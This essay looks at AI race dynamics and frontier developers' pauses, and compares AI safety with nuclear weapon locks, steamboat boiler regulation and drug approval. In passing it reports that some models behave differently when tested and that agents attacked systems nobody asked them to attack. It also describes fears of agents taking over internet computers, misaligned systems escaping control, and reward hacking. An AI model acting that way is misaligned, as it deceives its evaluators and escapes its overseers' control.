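CNAS reports that China's armed forces have also been looking to integrate language models into their command and intelligence systems. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles and found that officers and defence researchers had many worries about whether AI systems are trustworthy enough for war. The articles give experts' views and don't show what the armed forces have declined to use.

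In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so the ban would not cover a weapon that people could switch off, however unpredictable it was. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

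Britain's rules put more weight on understanding. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles, the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must provide for this from the start. The ministry added that complete transparency about how each system works was neither practicable nor desirable. Like the United States, Britain lets each project decide how much understanding is enough. The government is also moving quickly, and in 2025 it promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027.

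On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven, the American company Palantir's system for analysing battlefields and helping to identify targets. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* quotes the Polish defence minister as saying that Poland would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". France's domestic intelligence service, by contrast, is replacing Palantir with a French supplier. Both governments worried about depending on a foreign company. Keeping the servers in Poland makes it harder for an outsider to cut off the system, but does not help Polish officers understand why the system marked a building as a target.

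### Nuclear weapons and their locks

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon must always explode when the legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never dilemma". Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. Suppose a safety switch fails to prevent an explosion in one accident out of 1,000, and blocks one authorized detonation in 100. With two independent switches, only one accident in a million would cause an explosion, but almost 2% of the weapons would fail when needed.

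In the 1960s, one of the US Navy's missile warheads had a safety wire in its core, which a motor had to pull out before the warhead could explode. The wires became brittle, and engineers estimated that at least half of the warheads might have been duds. The judges who worried about an overly constrained model shutting down in battle had the same kind of failure in mind, where a safety feature stops a weapon from working.

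The United States had nuclear weapons for almost 17 years before it decided to lock them. In December 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases saw German fighter planes carrying American nuclear bombs, with a single American soldier on guard. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that only higher authorities can release.

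Presidents liked the locks on American nuclear weapons, which gave them more control over allies and junior officers. Some officers were less keen because they feared that a missing code would stop them from firing in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s. Britain's air force protected its nuclear bombs with little more than a bicycle-style key until it retired them in 1998.

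Codes don't prevent accidents. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed most of the steps needed to explode. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1968 the Pentagon required that new weapons have no more than a one in a million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident. By the mid-1970s engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, knew how to meet this standard and were urging the armed forces to modify or retire older designs.

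Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how slowly this happened. Modifying old weapons took money that the Air Force preferred to spend on new ones, and it didn't want to take weapons out of service while the Soviet Union had thousands. Bombers stayed on alert with some of the older designs until 1990, when the Cold War was ending. No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, so the government eventually got the safety it wanted. But for about 15 years it kept weapons that its own engineers had called unsafe, even though an accident would probably have killed Americans.

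### Where the comparison with AI fails

Sandia's engineers understood the weapons they wanted to fix well enough to identify the circuit that set off the explosives, isolate it and test each switch separately. They could then multiply the two small probabilities, as in the example above, because the switches failed for different reasons. A neural network has no equivalent circuit that engineers could isolate. Its abilities and its safety training are in the same weights, and a single unusual input might defeat several safeguards at once. Engineers can still restrict a model from outside, for example by denying it access to weapons or networks, but this works only as long as nobody needs the model to have that access.

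If a system has no parts that can be tested separately, testers have to test the whole system. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets the Pentagon's one-in-a-million standard would take about three million realistic trials without a failure. Some AI models also behave differently when tested, unlike bombs.

Unlike nuclear weapons, which stay in storage nearly all the time, AI is useful only if people keep using it. If the Department's three million staff, some of whom choose targets, each used a model once a day, even a failure rate of one in a million would mean about three failures a day.

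Governments own their nuclear weapons and control the material needed to make them, but private companies develop frontier models and sell them to almost anyone. An army that insisted on safer models would therefore be one customer among many. Models also change much faster than warheads. The Department wants each new one within 30 days, which should prevent it from keeping a dangerous model for 15 years when a safer one exists. But it would have to repeat its safety tests on every new model within a month.

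## Competition between developers, and the models they have held back

A developer can decide to deploy a system it considers dangerous because it expects a less careful rival to deploy one anyway. Suppose a developer believes that advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds the AI itself, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping would then make a good outcome less likely, even though going ahead carries a 20% chance of disaster. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used roughly these figures to defend Anthropic.

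Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls such a company a "rushed reasonable developer". This developer worries about the same risks as its critics, but has a competitor perhaps a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous to let that competitor catch up. It still takes safety measures, but only those that reduce risk most for the speed or usefulness they sacrifice. The weak point in its reasoning is its opinion of itself. If five developers each believe that they would succeed 80% of the time and everyone else 60%, all five go ahead, even though at most one of them can be right.

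Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubts that most developers are reluctant to race. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said many of them don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. He would expect progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the industry. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and said he is not a neutral party.

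### A race between two teams

Even developers who all fear a disaster can end up taking large risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

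Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time and has a 40% chance of ending up with a working AI. A team that drops to 0.7 wins often enough to more than offset the extra risk. Its rival then has the same reason to cut, and the table shows why both stop at 0.5.

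| Rival's safety | Own safety | Chance of winning | Chance of winning with an AI that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 59.5% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40.5% | 24.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 59.5% | 23.8% |

When both teams set their safety level at 0.5, neither can gain by changing only its own level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of success. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had a 50% chance of success.

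The general result comes from weighing two effects of a small cut in safety, *ε*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The two effects balance at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. A third team therefore lowers safety in the example to one third and raises the chance of disaster to 67%. Each team now wins less often, so it has less to lose by being careless, while a cut in safety improves its chances as much as before. If enmity falls to 0.5, the original two teams both choose full safety. They do the same if *µ* rises to 2, because skill then counts for more and skimping on safety for less.

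Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams learn how capable they are. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1:

| What the teams know | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has to accept the risk of low safety to have any chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2.

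More teams can sometimes make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability and *µ* is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model has a single finish line, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from small failures, as Shah expected them to. It also has no customers, courts or regulators, so the teams' only reason to be careful is their own fear of disaster. And it treats each team's capability as independent, although real followers learn a great deal from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow the Americans. If American developers held their models back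 for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. A leader that slows down may therefore lose less of its lead than the model implies.

### When safety gets more expensive

Armstrong and colleagues assume a fixed safety tax, in which each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, lets the tax vary. In its model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and making a system safe may cost more the better it performs.

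Suppose a developer spends $900 million on performance and $100 million on safety, and the price of computing then halves. The same budget now buys twice as much of both. If the more capable system needs twice as much safety work, it is as safe as the old one, but if it needs three times as much, it is more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes evenly matched developers safer only if raising both kinds of spending in proportion improves safety faster than performance. Otherwise, making computing more expensive would improve safety.

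The evidence on which case applies to AI is mixed. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's automated tests, however, seem to show better alignment in larger models. The misalignment score falls from 3.19 for the small model Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. But larger models are also better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not be real.

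A developer's lead matters in this model too. One that is far ahead can spend a lot on safety, more than one with an equal rival can. A small lead can be worst for safety, because those behind may give up safety to catch up. For the same reason, a subsidy to a careful developer can backfire by provoking its competitors to take more risks. Jensen and colleagues think it would probably be much better to offer cheaper computing to any developer that passes a safety audit.

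### Four models that developers held back

Developers have nevertheless held models back, sometimes at a real cost to themselves.

| Model | Main reason given | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Nine months | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | Help with biological weapons | Almost a week | Tests showed it was less capable than feared |
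| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | Hacking | About four months | Anthropic had safeguards for general release |
| Anthropic's next model (2026) | Alignment, and security against theft | At least six weeks | Due to end in January 2027 if Anthropic is satisfied |

Holding back a model protects the public only until somebody else can build a similar one. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version in February 2019. It had no commercial product at the time, so it lost little by waiting. Before it released the full model in November, two recent graduates had trained and published a copy of similar size.

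Anthropic had much more at stake in February 2025. Just before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release models of their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, recounts that he ordered more tests anyway and found the delay "painful". Anthropic's existing policy required it to strengthen its safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge build such weapons. If it couldn't do that at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

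In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before hackers had anything comparable. A review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This fits the race models, in which a developer with a clear lead can be more careful.

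On 9 June Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the gap in those safeguards led to the US directive that made Anthropic switch it off. Four months of restraint had therefore not settled whether the model was safe to release.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The first three cases in the table concerned what people might do with a model, but this pause and Anthropic's latest delay came after agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. In September, Amodei urged every developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers.

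### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the text-prediction stage) of its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

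The delay does much less to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The delay affects one training run, and Anthropic's researchers can meanwhile keep looking for better methods to use when the run begins.

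Anthropic's other new measure may do more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

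Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results and the earlier ones both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. But even if the true delays were twice as long, they would fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

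Some readers asked whether the delay was real. A LessWrong commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been moving its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

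Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, but the rise is poor evidence that they reward caution. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. Anthropic had also released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier, so its customers already had new models to use.

### Promises that depend on rivals

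Some developers have reserved the right to lower their standards if a competitor does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more careful than the other developer.

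Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

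That argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. But a second misaligned system is a new danger. If each of two systems has an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10%.

Such clauses also weaken laws like California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that relaxes its rules under a clause in its framework still meets that requirement. The least careful frontier developer, which may have made no commitments at all, can therefore lower the standard for the others without breaking a commitment.

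A promise can also be worthless from the start if it depends on what rivals do. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every competitor did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one competitor would always refuse. The delay announced in November did not depend on competitors doing the same.

### Whether careful developers pull others up

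Amodei thinks a careful developer can raise the standards of the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its good practices if they want to hire the same people. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers.

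Employees' demands for safety can work where customers have no influence. Researchers know what goes on inside a company, and a developer can't easily replace the best of them. But Redwood Research warns that a company under pressure from staff who haven't thought much about safety will do whatever most easily satisfies them, which may not reduce the risk.

Karnofsky expects the measures that spread among developers to be ones that demand little of them. He draws a comparison with campaigns for cage-free eggs, in which protesters targeted food companies directly. Many companies quickly promised to change, because changing cost them little and the protests were bad publicity. He estimates that they kept about 50% of those promises, maybe more. Karnofsky thinks similar pressure could get AI developers to adopt precautions that don't make them lose to competitors, but he doesn't think this would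 be enough, and he sees no way to make the risk low without government policy.

Anthropic's promise in September to embed outside evaluators is a recent test of Amodei's theory. The company committed to giving these experts roughly the same access as its employees, and OpenAI followed. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

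Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. The better practices don't justify the race to superintelligence if even the best of them are inadequate. Jensen and colleagues' model suggests that a careful developer with only a small lead may also provoke its rivals to cut back on safety. Whether Anthropic does more good than harm this way depends on how much it speeds up AI, which nobody has measured.

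### An agreed limit on capability

OpenAI would prefer all developers to accept the same limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want shared standards to avoid putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules.

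In the two-team race, if both teams agree to take full precautions, each one's chance of success doubles from 25% to 50%. But a team that secretly drops its safety level to 0.9 raises its own chance to 53.6%. The agreement would therefore be hard to keep, and the teams need some way to check on each other.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model as picking one of eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, pretraining loss. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set value until they met the safety conditions, starting with the ability to monitor their models.

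Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, though Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. But they assume the teams have no agreement, and they note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

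Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit on its own. It leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the reward-based second stage of training. IT之家 gives these figures for OpenAI's models from Kaplan's article:

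| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would lead them to use more reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because a model can learn to maximize a badly designed reward instead of doing what its developers want. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could use the time to find better ways of training.

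Kaplan would combine several checks: capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build the next one. The combination would be harder to get around than a single number, but also harder to agree on, because someone has to judge the results of each check.

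The two companies agree that developers shouldn't have to choose between being careful and keeping up, but neither can bring that about alone. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and need government support. Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small would probably also need an agreement with China.

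## Steam boilers and medicines: technologies used before they were understood

James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton, the leading British makers of steam engines in the late eighteenth century, held back high-pressure engines because they thought them too dangerous, as some AI developers have since done with their own technology. Watt and Boulton's engines ran on steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but Watt expected more explosions. Soon after the partners' patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England brought out high-pressure engines. Watt's warnings slowed the adoption of these engines in Britain but didn't stop it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, tells this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay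 reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

People don't generally refuse technologies they can't explain. For half a century, they travelled and worked beside boilers whose explosions nobody could properly explain, and patients still take drugs that nobody fully understands.

### Why high-pressure boilers spread

High-pressure engines suited the rivers of the American West. Fuel was plentiful there, while money and skilled workers were scarce, so boat owners wanted a simple, powerful engine and didn't mind if it was crude. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimate that travel on the western rivers grew from 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 2 billion in 1852.

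Public pressure made manufacturers add safety features, such as valves that let out steam when the pressure got too high and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. But the number of explosions kept rising. Engineers didn't understand what happened inside a boiler, and they had wrongly assumed that the people running it would be careful and competent. Some steamboat engineers had apprenticed for only three months, and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

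One theory about the explosions was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Another was that water entering a very hot boiler turned into high-pressure steam all at once. Many steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. In 1830 the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the researchers built a small glass boiler, blew up other boilers in a quarry, and refuted all three theories. They also found that steam pressure could force some of the metal out of a safety plug, which made the plug less reliable.

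Few people on the rivers heard about these results. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies, and members of Congress were still confused about the causes ten years later. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. The online collection *Boiler Explosions* records that a magazine still had to refute a theory of "explosive electricity" in 1872.

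Passengers couldn't judge a boiler's safety either. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a boiler safety bill, said he had never been in an accident on a steamboat and always asked when boarding whether the machinery was in good order. But crews had a strong incentive to say yes, and often didn't know what condition the machinery was in.

### The laws of 1838 and 1852

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter later put the deaths at about 3,270. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year, and the disaster prompted the House of Representatives to act.

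The resulting law required an inspection every six months but didn't say what inspectors should look for. Boat owners paid them $5 per inspection, their only income from the work. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, which should have made it easier for victims to sue. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

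In 1852 Congress passed a much stronger law. It created a federal service whose inspectors could order repairs and license engineers. Every boiler needed a safety valve in a locked case, so the crew couldn't tamper with it. Once a year inspectors had to fill each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure and see whether it held.

The figures in this table, calculated from the rates and mileages that Langlois and colleagues give, cover the western rivers.

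| Year | Person-miles | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 million | 4 | 30 | 80 |
| 1838 | 594 million | 14 | 282 | 24 |
| 1852 | 2,036 million | 16 | 238 | 8 |
| 1853 | 2,295 million | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1860 | 2,777 million | 6 | 111 | 2 |

John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the standard history, describes an unregulated system that failed until the government stepped in. Langlois and colleagues object that the risk per mile had been falling all along. They credit better pumps, gauges and iron, and perhaps closer supervision as boats came to have fewer owners. Between 1825 and 1852 the risk fell by 90%, but travel grew 40-fold, so the number of explosions quadrupled and newspapers had more disasters to report. AI accidents could also become more common while each use becomes safer, if use grows faster than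 the risk falls.

Passengers were not especially reckless to accept this risk. In the five years to 1852, boiler explosions killed about one person per 10 million person-miles, roughly the death rate per vehicle-mile of American cars in the mid-1940s. The comparison leaves out deaths from steamboat fires and sinkings, but stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were probably more dangerous than steamboats. People could decide from experience that a steamboat was worth the risk without knowing why boilers burst.

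The law of 1838 had no measurable effect. After the law of 1852, explosions fell from an average of about 8 per billion person-miles in the previous five years to about 2.4 in the next five. Langlois and colleagues estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 9.5 in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years. So the law made steamboats much safer at once, but the earlier trend would have brought most of that improvement by 1860.

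Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that early safety devices failed because engineers didn't understand boilers, and that accident rates fell quickly once they did. The water test suggests that they needed only part of the explanation. An inspector could carry it out even if he wrongly believed that boilers burst because hydrogen exploded inside them. But whoever designed the test had to know that boilers burst when the pressure exceeds the strength of the metal, and that a boiler that holds at 150 pounds per square inch will probably hold at 100. Nobody knows of a similar quantity that a tester could raise by half to find out whether a frontier model is safe in normal use.

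### Boiler insurers from 1866

The 1852 law didn't cover locomotives or factory boilers, and it didn't prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overcrowded and with a hastily patched boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from prison camps.

In 1866 a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Similar companies already existed in Britain. An insurer that passed a bad boiler had to pay if it exploded, whereas an inspector under the 1838 law earned $5 whether or not the boiler was sound. Insurers also had a reason to find out why boilers failed. The chief engineer of one British company published details of explosions from 1866 to 1871 (Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*).

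Boilers were well suited to this kind of insurance for three reasons that don't apply to frontier AI. An inspector could see corrosion or a blocked valve, explosions were frequent enough to show which precautions worked, and one factory's explosion didn't set off another's.

Even so, insurance alone was not enough, because factory owners could choose to go without it. American boilers still exploded about once a day in 1897. Britain enforced high standards in the late nineteenth century, and boiler explosions killed 14 people there in 1905, compared with 383 in the United States, which had only about twice as many people. American engineers later drew up uniform rules for building boilers, and many states made them compulsory.

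### Ether and other unexplained drugs

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from the man's neck. Surgeons in London were using ether before the end of the year. Nobody knew how it made people unconscious, and scientists still don't fully agree on how general anaesthetics work. But patients and surgeons could see the benefit within minutes, since without ether the patient would have been awake during the operation. Doctors also had some control over ether, because a patient who stopped breathing it in would normally wake up.

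The dangers of early anaesthetics were hard to judge. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died after breathing chloroform, then a new anaesthetic, for the removal of a toenail. Doctors kept using chloroform while they argued for decades about why it occasionally killed healthy patients.

Many modern drugs are also poorly understood. Studies found that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target, the molecule in the body on which a drug mainly acts, and that up to 18% had no well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, later looked for the missing targets by comparing the drugs' chemical structures with those of substances whose targets were known. Scientists had already reported most of the missing targets, but the databases didn't include them. After this search, only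 13 of about 1,400 drugs approved in the United States, less than 1%, had no plausible target.

That figure understates what is still unknown, because a drug may bind to a known target in a test tube but help patients in some other way. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues say that their targets are plausible but not proven explanations. They also couldn't find a target for metformin, a diabetes drug that is among the most widely prescribed in the world. More recently, *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* classed 49 of 583 FDA approvals between 2013 and 2023, or about 8%, as having an unclear mechanism. The share of unexplained drugs therefore depends heavily on what counts as an explanation.

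Accepted explanations can also be wrong. Reference works said that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors, two kinds of protein that respond to the body's chemical signals. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found in tests that it had almost no effect on either and acted on other receptors instead. Doctors had been prescribing it with the wrong explanation, but the error did not affect whether the drug relieved nausea.

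The FDA can approve a drug without a known mechanism if the drug is safe and has some benefit, as *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* points out. Knowing the mechanism can still help a company anticipate side effects, and sometimes lets it shorten or skip one stage of testing. A drug company therefore has a commercial reason to look for the mechanism, much as Amodei hopes AI developers will, but it can sell the drug before finding it.

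### Controlled trials and the drug laws of 1938 and 1962

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. In 1937, a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was named Elixir Sulfanilamide, and an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, which this one did not.

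Congress had been considering a new drug law for years and passed one in 1938 because of the deaths. Companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, but they did not have to explain how it worked. A simple animal test would have revealed the poison in the elixir, regardless of what anyone believed about how sulfanilamide fought infections.

Showing that a drug helps patients is harder, because many people get better or worse without it. The British Medical Research Council dealt with this problem in a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948. The researchers randomly assigned 107 patients to streptomycin and bed rest or to bed rest alone. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Random assignment made the two groups similar on average in every other respect, including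 ones nobody had thought of, so the researchers could attribute the difference in deaths to the drug without knowing how it acted on the bacteria.

Trials can also show that a convincing explanation leads to bad treatment. In the 1980s many American doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The doctors understood part of the mechanism, but their treatment was killing patients. People who hope to make AI safe by explaining it also risk relying on an explanation that is only partly right.

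The second American law followed the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies around the world were born with severe defects, such as missing or shortened limbs. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey of the FDA had repeatedly refused to approve the drug, finding the evidence of its safety inadequate. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but the company seeking approval had to show that the drug was safe, and it couldn't.

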